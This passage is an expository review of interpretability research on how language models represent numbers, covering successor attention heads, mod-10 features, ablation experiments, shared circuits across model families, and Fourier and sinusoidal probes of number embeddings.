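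This would explain why the success rates above cover only upward edits. The last row of the table changes 26 to 23. The edit replaces the remainder, but the rest of the vector still indicates a number of about 26. The head would receive a remainder that favours 24 and a size that counts against every number below 26. With an upward edit from 23 to 26, the remainder and the size agree, because the remainder favours 27, which is larger than both numbers.

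*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (2025) studied how a model with 1,024 attention heads infers from examples which number k to add. Three heads accounted for most of the model's ability to do this. Each encoded k in six dimensions, four tracking the units digit with sine and cosine functions and two tracking the overall size. Successor heads may separate the units digit from size in a similar way, but nobody seems to have isolated the directions that encode size in a successor head.

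### How many models have mod-10 features?

Gould and colleagues say that mod-10 features underlie succession in models of different architectures and sizes. They analyzed Pythia-1.4B and repeated the analysis in two other models, Pythia-2.8B and one GPT-2 Medium model. Pythia-2.8B is larger than Pythia-1.4B but belongs to the same family and has the same tokenizer and training text, so it adds evidence about size but very little about other families.

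The only model from outside the Pythia family is Celebrimbor, a GPT-2 Medium model trained by Stanford CRFM rather than OpenAI. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* lists it among five GPT-2 Medium models that the centre trained on OpenWebText. It has 24 layers of 16 heads, according to its configuration file. Finding the features in Celebrimbor is meaningful because a different group trained it on different text.

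Two families is still a small sample, and they are similar in that both have single tokens for most numbers below 1,000. Llama-2, the third family with reported successor heads, has single tokens only for the ten digits. Each digit has a different remainder, so the same experiment on Llama-2's numerals could not reveal a feature that several numbers share.

The five Stanford models would also allow a more controlled comparison, because Stanford CRFM (2021) trained them with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. The result for Celebrimbor covers only one seed. Testing all five models could show whether the features appear with every seed or only some.

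Evidence for remainders in other families is stronger, but it does not involve successor heads. Using base-10 probes, Levy and Geva could read every digit of a number correctly about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which gives each digit its own token. In most other bases, accuracy was no higher than about 20%. Their probes also worked on numbers written as words, without training on any. They note that Gould and colleagues did not look beyond the units digit, so it is unknown whether successor heads also use separate features for the tens digit, which must change along with the remainder when a head takes 29 to 30.

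Arora and colleagues found individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that carry information about remainders, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the answer (its remainder when divided by 10), they looked for neurons whose contribution to the output separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. They scored each neuron by the probability that its contribution is higher for a random sum ending in the digit than for a random sum that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance, and scores near 0 or 1 are both informative. For every digit, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or above, or 0.1 or below. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999.

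Running the same search for every divisor from 2 to 9 tested whether it would turn up spurious patterns. The search found one neuron that separates odd sums from even ones and another, in the final layer, that responds to divisibility by 5. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The preference for 10 is therefore not a pattern the method would find for every divisor.

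These neurons are in layers 19 to 31 of a 32-layer model and represent the last digit of an answer, whereas the mod-10 features are present after the first MLP block and represent the input. Llama 3.1 may well have similar features for its inputs, but these neurons are not evidence that a successor head reads such features.

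## Do models depend on successor heads to continue a sequence?

To find out whether Pythia-1.4B uses its successor head, L12H0, Gould and colleagues measured how much the head helps the model on ordinary text. They drew 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training text, and tested the head at every position.

The researchers mainly used direct-effect mean ablation. They first ran the model normally on the passage, then replaced the head's output in the final residual stream with its average output and recomputed the logits. Later components had already responded to the original output, so the change in the logits measured only the head's direct effect.

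They looked at positions in the text that were winning cases or loss-reducing cases. In a winning case, ablating L12H0 lowers the logit of the correct next token more than ablating any of the model's other 383 heads does. In a loss-reducing case, ablating L12H0 raises the model's loss, even slightly, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

### Succession, acronyms and copying

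Gould and colleagues sorted these positions into four behaviours, using rules about which tokens the head attended to and which token came next.

| Behaviour | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | the next token is the successor of one of the five most-attended tokens | "14- and" continues with "15" |
| Acronym | the next token is an acronym whose last letter begins the most-attended token | "Microsoft Test Manager (" continues with "MT" |
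| Copying | the next token is a repeat of one of the five most-attended tokens | a name that appears again |
| Larger item | the next token comes later in a sequence than one of the five most-attended tokens, but is not a successor | the head attends to "first" and the text continues with "third" |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss. Acronyms, copying and larger items together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% came from positions that fitted none of the four rules. Succession was also the most common behaviour among the winning cases, where copying was negligible.

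L12H0 therefore has several functions, and succession provides less than half of its measured benefit in ordinary text. These functions can favor different continuations. In an example from Gould and colleagues, "the First Limited Corporation," could be followed by either "Second" or "FLC".

The rules are approximate. If "3" is among the five most-attended tokens and the text continues with "4", the position counts as succession even if the head helped for some other reason. One of the sampled winning cases, "More than two-" followed by "thirds", is hard to classify because the index rises by one but the domain changes from number words to fractions.

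The 38.2% is a share of what the head does for the model, not of the model's ability to continue sequences. Measuring how much of that ability comes from the head would take prompts that require counting.

### Numbered lists

Gould and colleagues collected 64 prompts from real text in which the next token continues a numbered list. The lists included footnotes, citations, lettered points and Roman numerals. One prompt, "(A) Colony formation and (", continues with "B". L12H0 was the winning head in all 64 prompts.

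This result would be very unlikely by chance in a model with 384 heads. It shows that L12H0 makes the largest direct contribution of any head, but not that the model would fail without it. If L12H0 added 2 to the logit of "7" and the next most helpful head added 1, L12H0 would win, yet "7" might still be the most likely token without it. Gould and colleagues' conclusion that successor heads are necessary for numbered lists therefore goes further than this evidence supports.

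### Direct and indirect effects

A head can also help by changing what later components do. To measure this indirect effect, the researchers ablate the head, let the later components respond, and restore the head's original output at the end. To measure the total effect, they ablate the head without restoring its output.

Gould and colleagues repeated the analysis of loss-reducing cases for each effect. With resampling ablation, which substitutes the head's output on randomly chosen text, the shares of the reduced loss were:

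| Effect | Succession | Acronyms | Larger items | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Indirect | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |
| Total | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |

Mean ablation gave a similar pattern, with succession accounting for 38.2% of the direct effect, 6.5% of the indirect effect and 27% of the total effect. L12H0 seems to promote successors mainly by writing them directly into the residual stream. Nearly three-quarters of its indirect benefit falls outside all four behaviours.

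Gould and colleagues also argue that the direct effect is the largest. The shares alone are not enough to show this, because each row's shares are percentages of a different total. However, the total share for succession is much closer to the direct share than to the indirect one, which is what we would expect if most of the head's benefit were direct.

### The other parts of the circuit

To continue a sequence, a model needs more than a head that increments the last item. It also has to detect the sequence and find its most recent member. Lan and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B for all the components involved, using sequences of digits, number words and months.

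In GPT-2 Small, they placed four-item sequences among other words, as in "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." They measured the difference between the logits of the correct next item and the last item shown. They went through the model's heads and MLP blocks, replacing each one's output with its average on prompts whose items were in random order. If the logit difference fell below 80% of its original value, they kept the component. Otherwise they left it ablated. After repeated passes, the remaining components formed the circuit for that task.

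The circuits for the three tasks had several heads in common. This table gives the fall in performance when Lan and colleagues removed one more head from each circuit:

| Model | Head | Suggested role | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.1 | detects repeated tokens | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.4 | detects items in sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| GPT-2 Small | 7.11 | passes on recent items | 42% | 45% | 45% |
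| GPT-2 Small | 9.1 | successor head | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.25 | detects items in sequence | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 16.0 | unclear | 27% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.17 | successor head | 57% | 40% | 27% |

Lan and colleagues inferred most of these roles from attention patterns. For example, they gave GPT-2 Small a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order. In head 4.4, months attended to earlier months, but numerals did not attend to earlier numerals, so the head seems to respond to items that are in sequence.

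The successor head matters in both models, but its relative importance differs. In Llama-2-7B, removing the successor head (20.17) hurt performance more than removing either of the other two heads on every task. In GPT-2 Small, removing head 7.11 hurt performance more than removing the successor head (9.1) on every task, and removing the MLP block in layer 9 reduced performance by over 90%. Lan and colleagues suggest that this block is mainly responsible for finding the next item, while the successor head may only strengthen the answer or serve as a backup.

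A difference in architecture may reconcile that result with the large direct effect in Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-2 Small, head 9.1 can pass its result to the MLP block in its own layer, while in Pythia's parallel design, L12H0 can influence only the blocks in later layers.

### How many heads can a model lose?

The percentages in the table probably overstate how much a complete model depends on each head, because Lan and colleagues removed the heads from circuits after already removing the rest of the model, including any components that might have compensated.

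In tests on the whole of Llama-2-7B, they set the outputs of selected heads to zero and counted the prompts that the model no longer completed correctly. For a simple sequence such as "1 2 3", they had to remove about 40 to 80 heads before most prompts failed. They suggest that their circuits, which contain 80 to 90 heads each, may include many backups. So although Llama-2-7B uses its successor head to count, it does not seem to depend on that head alone.

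Removing a whole circuit had a much larger effect. It broke 96% to 100% of the sequences that go up by one, compared with 3% for random sets of 100 heads. It also broke at least 98% of two-digit additions, compared with 33% for the random sets. This is evidence that counting and addition share heads, but the successor head is only one of more than 80 in each circuit, so the damage to addition may come from other heads.

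Removing only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 had a moderate effect on harder questions. On questions about which month it will be after a given number of months, removing these heads made 37% of the previously correct answers wrong, compared with 13% when three random heads were removed. Lan and colleagues regard this as weaker evidence because the model was already unreliable on these questions.

### Removing heads chosen by where they attend

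Xu reached a more sceptical conclusion in a June 2026 preprint. In each of his three models, he ablated the five heads that attended most to the last item shown and measured how often the model still continued his 118 sequences correctly.

For comparison, he ablated five other heads from the same layers, repeating the random choice ten times. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Five selected heads | Five random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
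|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38 | −21 ± 30 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −81 | −58 ± 18 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −2 | −21 ± 32 |

Removing the five selected heads from OLMo 1B reduced its accuracy to zero, but most of that drop may have nothing to do with sequences. All five heads were in layer 0, where heads do essential early processing of the input, and removing five random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 58 points on average.

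The random results in Pythia 1B ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, so the drop of 38 points for the selected heads is well within that range. Xu's first random set produced a drop of only 3 points, which would have made the selected heads look more than ten times as important as random ones, but with ten draws the ratio fell to 1.8.

In OLMoE, the selected heads hardly mattered. Xu found a much larger effect when he removed previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the preceding token. Accuracy fell by 58 points in OLMoE and by 28 in Pythia 1B. He considers these results more reliable because the heads are not concentrated in layer 0, but he did not include them in his comparison with ten random draws. The OLMoE set also had eight heads rather than five.

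Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build sequence continuation and similar tasks on top of previous-token heads. The evidence so far comes from three tasks in one such model, and Xu presents the idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies don't necessarily conflict over how much successor heads matter, because the five heads Xu removed may not have included one. He selected heads by where they attend, not by what their weights cause them to output.

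Gould and colleagues found high scores on Roman numerals in Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, so Pythia 1B very probably has a successor head. But Xu selected five heads in Pythia 1B, and elsewhere he classifies one of them, head 0 of layer 7, as an induction head.

The importance of previous-token heads is not evidence against successor heads either, because removing a head that supplies information about earlier items could ruin the prediction even if another head does the incrementing. In GPT-2 Small, Lan and colleagues found head 7.11, which behaves partly as a previous-token head, in the same circuit as the successor head. Something similar may happen in OLMoE, although nobody appears to have tested it.

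The conflict is therefore mostly about the definition of a successor head. Xu's results are still evidence that attention to the last item is a poor way to find the heads a model needs to continue a sequence. A direct test of whether OLMo and OLMoE depend on successor heads would calculate every head's successor score, ablate the highest-scoring heads, and compare the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

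### Other training runs

All these experiments studied particular trained models, and retraining a model from a different random seed might change which heads do the task. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models, making 50 copies of each design with two, four or eight layers and five of each 12-layer design. The copies of each design differed only in their random seed.

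One study compared attention heads across copies of a model by their attention patterns on the same prompts. It matched each head in one copy with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity, out of a maximum of 1, was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable in deeper models. Training with AdamW, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads more alike across copies with almost no change in the models' predictive performance.

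L12H0 is just past the middle of Pythia-1.4B's 24 layers, so its attention pattern may be among the less reproducible ones. That would not rule out a successor head in a retrained copy of the model, because the comparison by Bali and colleagues, like Xu's selection method, does not measure what a head writes. Two copies could each have a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", even if the two heads attend rather differently or are in different layers.

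Their results on the residual stream fit this possibility. The stream was consistently more similar across copies than the individual heads were, which suggests that networks can reach similar intermediate results with different heads. Xu also cites a small model that was trained six times and had its induction heads in different places each time. Weak universality, in which models have the same kinds of component but not identical ones, allows for these differences.

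### Are these parts specific to sequences?

Lan and colleagues interpret the components shared by digits, number words and months as a common mechanism for continuing sequences. But the model may need those components for almost everything it does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, raise this objection to work on shared circuits, including Lan and colleagues'.

They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks included addition and school science questions, but not sequence continuation. When they built circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on how they found the circuits. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their task, with gaps of 29.4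 and 26.8 points, but the neurons in them varied greatly from one example to the next.

Much of the overlap consists of MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits for all six tasks were MLP blocks. The objection is therefore strongest for the layer 9 MLP block in GPT-2 Small. Removing it destroys sequence continuation, but might damage many other abilities just as badly.

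The objection is weaker for the heads, because Lan and colleagues tested one unrelated circuit. Earlier research had found a circuit in GPT-2 Small that identifies who receives something in a sentence. It uses all 12 MLP blocks and 26 heads, including head 0.1 but not 4.4, 7.11 or 9.1. When Lan and colleagues kept only this circuit, the model ranked the last item shown above the correct next one on all three sequence tasks. So the MLP blocks could not continue a sequence with just any set of heads.

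Testing one unrelated task is not enough to show that any single head is used only for sequences. L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B is not used only for sequences, since removing its contribution also makes the model worse at predicting acronyms.

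## How alike are number representations in different model families?

Few researchers have looked for successor heads outside GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, but several groups have compared number embeddings across a much wider range of models. These comparisons take little compute because they use only the vectors in a model's vocabulary table, without running the model on any text. In families that have single tokens for multi-digit numbers, the number embeddings share the same periods and much of the same geometry. There is far less evidence about families that split every number into digits.

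### Spectra in numerical order

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, analysed GPT-2 XL's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520. GPT-2 has a single token for each of these numbers, but not for 521. They took the Fourier transform of each embedding coordinate across the numbers in order, then combined the results for all coordinates to measure the strength of each period.

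The result depends on this order, because shuffling the vectors would spread the power over all frequencies. A peak therefore reflects how the vectors relate to the sequence of numbers.

The spectrum of GPT-2 XL's number embeddings has peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A period of 2.5 means four cycles every ten numbers, so that peak belongs to the same ten-step pattern as the others. Zhou and colleagues found similar spectra in other pretrained models. When they trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on only addition problems, its embeddings had no such peaks, so the method does not produce them from every set of number vectors.

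A spectrum also has a geometric meaning. If the list of numbers is treated as a loop, the embeddings satisfy

Σ e(n)·e(n + k) = Σ |F(ν)|² cos(2πνk),

where the left side sums over all numbers n and the right side over all frequencies ν. The left side measures how similar numbers k steps apart are on average. Strong power at period 10 raises this similarity for numbers 10, 20 or 30 apart and lowers it for numbers 5 or 15 apart.

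Fu and colleagues extended the comparison to many more models. They divided each spectrum by its median, so a spike shows how far one frequency exceeds a typical one in the same model. They tested the transformers GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama-3, Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They also tested Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear, which replace some or all of standard attention with mechanisms that carry a running summary of the text, and GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a fixed vector without a deep network. All of these systems had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

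The result for GloVe is the most surprising because it shows that the spikes can arise without attention or a stack of layers. FastText is weaker evidence because its method can build a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so numbers with the same ending may have similar vectors simply because they share digits. Even a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text has peaks at these periods, which may help explain why the spikes arise.

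### Comparing every pair of numbers

Two models whose spectra have the same spikes could still arrange individual numbers differently, because a spectrum describes only average similarity. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared these arrangements in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*.

The comparison used representational similarity analysis, which does not require the models' coordinates to match. This method measures how similar the representations of each pair of numbers are within one model, does the same in a second model, and correlates the two lists of similarities. With 1,000 numbers, each list has 499,500 entries. The correlation is higher if 37 is closer to 47 than to 42 in both models.

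Similarities between tokens will match to some extent in any two models trained on English text. Štefánik and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 1,000 random word pieces found in every model's vocabulary. The numbers scored higher than the word pieces for every pair of models. The match was weaker for some models, especially those in the Phi family.

Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the models have equivalent similarity structures, but this goes beyond the evidence because the results for Phi are weaker. The baseline comparison also doesn't show which features of numbers the models represent alike. Unlike random word pieces, numbers have a natural order, so models that merely put nearby numbers close together would also beat the baseline.

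They also compared the periods directly. They reduced each model's embeddings to their main directions of variation, computed the spectrum, and listed the k strongest frequencies. For each pair of models, they divided the number of frequencies on both lists by the number on at least one. With k = 63, this ratio was 1 for every pair, so all eight models have the same 63 strongest frequencies, though not necessarily in the same order.

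The researchers chose 63 after seeing the results, because it was the largest k that gave perfect agreement. Chance still cannot explain the result. A list of 1,000 numbers has 500 distinct frequencies, and two random selections of 63 would share only about eight. The agreement also extends well beyond periods 2, 5 and 10, since only five of the 500 frequencies belong to a pattern that repeats every ten steps. The other shared frequencies probably include some with long periods, which track a number's size, and some from patterns that repeat every hundred steps.

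### Decoding numbers from their embeddings

Models could share a geometry that is too imprecise to identify individual numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) tests this possibility on Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The difficulty is that a model has only one embedding for each number. An ordinary classifier that has never seen the vector for 42 has no way to predict 42. Each of the four probes they compared therefore builds in an assumption about how numbers relate to one another:

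| Probe | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | aᵀx + b | values lie along a straight line |
| Logarithmic | exp(aᵀx + b) − 1 | logarithms of the values lie along a straight line |
| Binary | (W_out B)ᵀ(W_in x) | B contains the binary digits of each number |
| Sinusoidal | (W_out S)ᵀ(W_in x) | S contains the values of sine and cosine waves at each number |

Here x is the embedding, and the probe learns a, b, W_in and W_out. The first two probes produce a value, which Kadlčík and colleagues rounded to the nearest whole number. The other two score every candidate number, and the one with the highest score is the prediction. The researchers held out a twentieth of the numbers at a time, trained each probe on the rest, and tested it on the held-out numbers.

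The sinusoidal probe was consistently the most accurate and was nearly perfect for most models. In Llama 3.2 1B, its only errors were on 0, 4, 977 and 999. Its accuracy fell to zero on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, so its success did not come from an ability to fit any data.

Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers to fit the pattern. This reduced the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. The test is small, but it suggests that the model adds more accurately when its embeddings follow the pattern.

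OLMo 2 32B was an exception, as its embeddings had little of the wave-like structure and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. OLMo 2 1B, whose embeddings have the structure, got 22% of additions and 28% of subtractions wrong. Wave-like structure in the embeddings is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good arithmetic, although OLMo 2 32B may still form it in later layers.

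This exception matters for the claim that number representations are almost perfectly universal. Štefánik and colleagues compared OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 models, but because of hardware limits they left out those with more than 30 billion parameters, including the one model in these families known to differ.

### From layer to layer

To follow numbers beyond the embeddings, Štefánik and colleagues designed a stricter probe in which each direction corresponds to a single wave. Given an activation x, the score for a candidate number n is

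s(n) = Σ aⱼ · sin(φⱼ + fⱼn) · (wⱼ·x), summed over the waves j.

The probe learns a direction wⱼ for each wave, along with the wave's amplitude aⱼ, phase φⱼ and frequency fⱼ. It predicts the number with the highest score. Because the waves have a value at every whole number, the probe can predict numbers that were missing from its training data.

Suppose x encodes 37 on circles of periods 10 and 100, and the probe has a sine and a cosine wave for each period. With equal amplitudes, the score simplifies to

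s(n) = cos(2π(n − 37)/10) + cos(2π(n − 37)/100).

The score is 2 for 37 and about 1.81 for both 38 and 47. The lower score comes from the short period for 38 and from the long period for 47.

Štefánik and colleagues trained probes on every layer of six models, using numbers in recipes, medical codes, dated legal documents and mathematical problems. They compared the new sinusoidal probe with the earlier one and other types. Both sinusoidal probes exceeded 80% accuracy in nearly all cases and 90% in most. The new probe's accuracy fell below 80% mainly in the first and last layers, where information about a number is spread over many more directions.

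In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer also worked well on most of the others, except the first and last. The researchers then trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the layer they had left out. Accuracy was close to 100% for intermediate layers in all six models.

Transformer design explains much of this transfer, because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the earlier contents in place. Štefánik and colleagues probed the parts of each layer in Llama 3.2 1B and found that the final output of the attention heads largely lacked the sinusoidal pattern, and that the MLP block restored much of it. Transfer between layers is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than agreement between models that different organisations trained separately.

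In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on natural text. This is probably because the words around the number hardly change in a template such as "12 + 30 =", so a probe can rely on directions that identify the number there but carry other information elsewhere. Those directions are unreliable in varied text, so training on it favors directions that work across contexts.

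This limits what researchers can conclude from probes trained on bare numbers and sums. A probe that works on sums may not work on a recipe or a news report, and if it fails on ordinary text, the reason may be only that it learned the wrong directions.

### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva describe number representations in terms of decimal digits. For a digit t in base b, they fit a linear map from the activation to the point (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)). The angle of the map's output gives the predicted digit. They gave the models bare numbers up to 2,000, using 1,800 to fit the map and 200 to test it.

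These probes usually recovered every digit in base 10, but placing all the numbers on one circle with 2,000 closely spaced marks gave the exact number less than 1% of the time.

The circle for the units digit is exactly a Fourier feature of period 10. The circle for the tens digit differs from a Fourier feature of period 100 because it places every number from 30 to 39 at 108°, while the Fourier feature moves gradually from 108° for 30 to 140.4° for 39.

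This difference is too small for the probes to show which description is right. Rotating the period-100 circle back by 16.2° puts every number within 16.2° of the mark for its tens digit. The marks are 36° apart, so rounding to the nearest one gives the correct digit. A digit probe can therefore succeed on a model that has only Fourier features. To tell the two descriptions apart, researchers would have to check whether the angle for the tens digit stays fixed from 30 to 39 or changes gradually.

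The same relationship may explain why base 5 came closest to base 10, although its accuracy was still much lower. In base 5, the last, second-last and third-last digits of a number repeat every 5, 25 and 125 steps, respectively. These periods divide evenly into 10, 100 and 1,000, so a model with decimal patterns that repeat at those intervals would also carry some information about base-5 digits.

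### Periods and size

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) argues instead that models encode a number's value along a straight line. Zhu, Dai and Sui trained probes to predict log₂(x) from a model's hidden representation of a number x. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values but rarely identified the exact number, as Levy and Geva point out.

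Both can be true because a high correlation allows substantial errors. If a probe overestimates log₂(x) by 0.1, its estimate of x is about 7% too high, so its estimate for 500 would be about 536. Errors of this size would make nearly every prediction wrong but barely affect a correlation over numbers from 1 to 1,000.

Levy and Geva also argue that a model relying on approximate values should make small errors. They asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected only one digit of the answer. This pattern is hard to explain if the model represents only the size of numbers, although the errors could also come from how it adds or produces the answer.

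Kadlčík and colleagues say that the success of their sinusoidal probe contradicts the linear account. It does contradict the idea that a line best describes the embeddings, but they could still have a direction for size, because a vector can encode size in some dimensions and periods in others. Zhou and colleagues found signs of both in GPT-2, whose number embeddings cluster by magnitude and by whether the number is a multiple of 10.

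The sinusoidal probe may itself use size. A wave with a very long period is almost straight over part of its cycle, so it can increase steadily from 0 to 999, much as a linear or logarithmic component would. The accounts are therefore hard to tell apart at low frequencies. They differ mainly over the short periods, which a purely linear account leaves out.

Levy and Geva's edits to Llama 3 8B are evidence that those shorter periods matter. Reversing one digit's circle produced the exact number intended 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, while changing the vector along a linear size direction did so less than 1% of the time. The test counted only exact answers, which favours the circles. Changing the size might still have moved the answer by roughly the right amount.

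### Models that split numbers into digits

The claim that these representations are universal is based on a selected group of models. Kadlčík, Štefánik and their colleagues chose families that have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Fu and colleagues probed individual numbers in models that also have separate tokens for most of these integers.

This selection is unavoidable when studying embeddings. A model with number tokens only for 0 to 9 has ten points to analyse. Their spectrum contains only multiples of 1/10, so a peak at period 10 would have no close neighbours to stand out from. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Štefánik and colleagues include Gemma or Qwen, two major families that split numbers into single digits.

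Researchers can still look for number features in the later layers of such models. Levy and Geva's base-10 probes recovered all 200 test numbers from the best layer of Mistral 7B. The probes read the activations at the last digit, where the units digit is the current token. The tens and hundreds digits are a better test because attention has to bring information about them from earlier positions.

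There is also some evidence that Gemma represents numbers similarly to Llama 3 and Mistral. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) finds that Gemma's activations cluster by digit, with the clusters arranged in a circle in deeper layers. On three-digit arithmetic problems, probes recovered the model's output accurately from those layers, although linear probes did poorly. However, a circle of ten digits does not show that Gemma represents whole numbers with the same set of periods as Llama 3.

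The probe of Qwen2.5-1.5B described earlier found a direction along which the digits 0 to 9 line up in order. This ordering does not show whether Qwen's number representations also have repeating components with the same periods as those found in other families.

Language also limits the selection of models. Štefánik and colleagues note that their models are centred on English, while Chinese and Japanese often group large numbers by ten thousands. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-Linear, both from Chinese developers, have the usual spikes at 2, 5 and 10, but those spikes are for numerals below 1,000, where grouping by ten thousands would hardly matter.

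A fairer comparison would use activations from later layers, where every model has to combine the parts of longer numbers. Štefánik and colleagues showed that their probe can track this process in Llama 3.2 1B. It was 99% accurate at identifying a long number's second-to-last token from the activation at the last token. Accuracy fell sharply for numbers longer than three tokens and was near zero for a token five places back.

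Applying the same approach to Gemma and Qwen would require some care, because these models start from the same embedding of 7 at the last digit of 17, 27 and 37. Activations at that position could therefore repeat every ten steps even if the model had learned nothing about multi-digit numbers. A pattern with a period of 100 would be more informative, because the model can only produce it by combining the last digit with information from the tens digit.

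## Does a repeating pattern in number embeddings show that a model encodes remainders?

A repeating pattern in number embeddings does not necessarily show that a model encodes remainders. A Fourier spike at period 10 means that the embeddings of numbers ending in the same digit have something in common on average, but a linear probe may still be unable to find the last digit of any particular number from its embedding.

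Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways in which models can agree. In spectral convergence, their embeddings have Fourier spikes at the same periods. In geometric convergence, numbers with the same remainder also form groups that a linear probe can separate. Every system in their survey of spectra showed spectral convergence, but some models with clear spikes lack geometric convergence.

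### What the spectrum measures

Take the numbers from 0 to N − 1 and a period T that divides N. Numbers with the same remainder r form a class of N/T members. Let μ_r be the average embedding of class r, and μ the average of all N embeddings. Two matrices describe how the classes are arranged:

S_B = (1/T) Σ (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ, summed over the T classes,

S_W = (1/N) Σ (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ, summed over all n, where r is the remainder of n.

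S_B is the between-class scatter, which measures how far apart the class averages are. S_W is the within-class scatter, which measures how far individual numbers are from their own class average. The trace of either matrix, written Tr, is the total spread over all coordinates.

The total power of a pattern that repeats every T steps is

Φ_T = Σ |F(ℓ/T)|², summed over ℓ = 1, …, T − 1.

These frequencies, 1/T and its multiples, are the harmonics of period T. At each of them, the wave exp(−2πiℓn/T) has the same value for every number in a class, so the sum over N numbers reduces to a sum over T class averages:

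F(ℓ/T) = (√N/T) Σ μ_r · exp(−2πiℓr/T), summed over r.

Subtracting μ from every embedding changes only F(0), which Φ_T leaves out, so μ_r − μ can replace μ_r. Adding the squared lengths over all ℓ then multiplies the sum of |μ_r − μ|² by T, a standard property of the Fourier transform. This gives

Φ_T = (N/T²) · T · Σ |μ_r − μ|² = N · Tr(S_B).

One remark in the paper inverts this relation, giving Φ_T as Tr(S_B)/N, but the proof in its appendix has it the right way round.

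Φ_T therefore depends only on the class averages. A probe also needs the members of each class to be close enough to their average, which Φ_T does not measure.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Fu and colleagues prove that if Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance. They also prove that Φ_T can be arbitrarily large while the best linear probe does barely better than chance.

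The first part is true of probes fitted in the usual way, such as the logistic regression they use, but not of every linear rule. Suppose three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have the values 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, so Φ_2 is zero, but a rule that classifies a number as even when its value is negative, and odd otherwise, is right for four of the six.

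To prove the second part, they use embeddings with a single coordinate. For T = 10, these are

e(n) = A · (n mod 10) + B · ⌊n/10⌋,

where ⌊n/10⌋ is the number without its last digit. A sets the distance between the class averages, and B affects only the spread within each class.

With A = 1 and B = 10, the embedding of each number is the number itself. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, those ending in r average r + 495, and the overall average is 499.5. The averages for the ten last digits therefore differ from the overall average by −4.5, −3.5 and so on up to 4.5. The mean square of these differences is 8.25, so Φ_10 = 1,000 × 8.25 = 8,250. The variance among numbers with the same last digit is 83,325, about 10,000 times the 8.25 between last digits.

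A ten-way linear classifier computes a score wx + b for each digit and picks the highest. If the numbers lie on a line, this divides them into at most ten intervals, each assigned to a different digit. An interval of L consecutive numbers contains any given last digit at most (L + 9)/10 times. Over ten intervals covering 1,000 numbers, the classifier therefore gets at most (1,000 + 90)/10 = 109 right, compared with 100 for guessing.

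Nine runs of 101 numbers and one of 91 reach this limit. The first run, from 0 to 100, contains eleven numbers ending in 0, and the second, from 101 to 201, contains eleven ending in 1. The pattern continues to the last run, from 909 to 999, which contains ten ending in 9.

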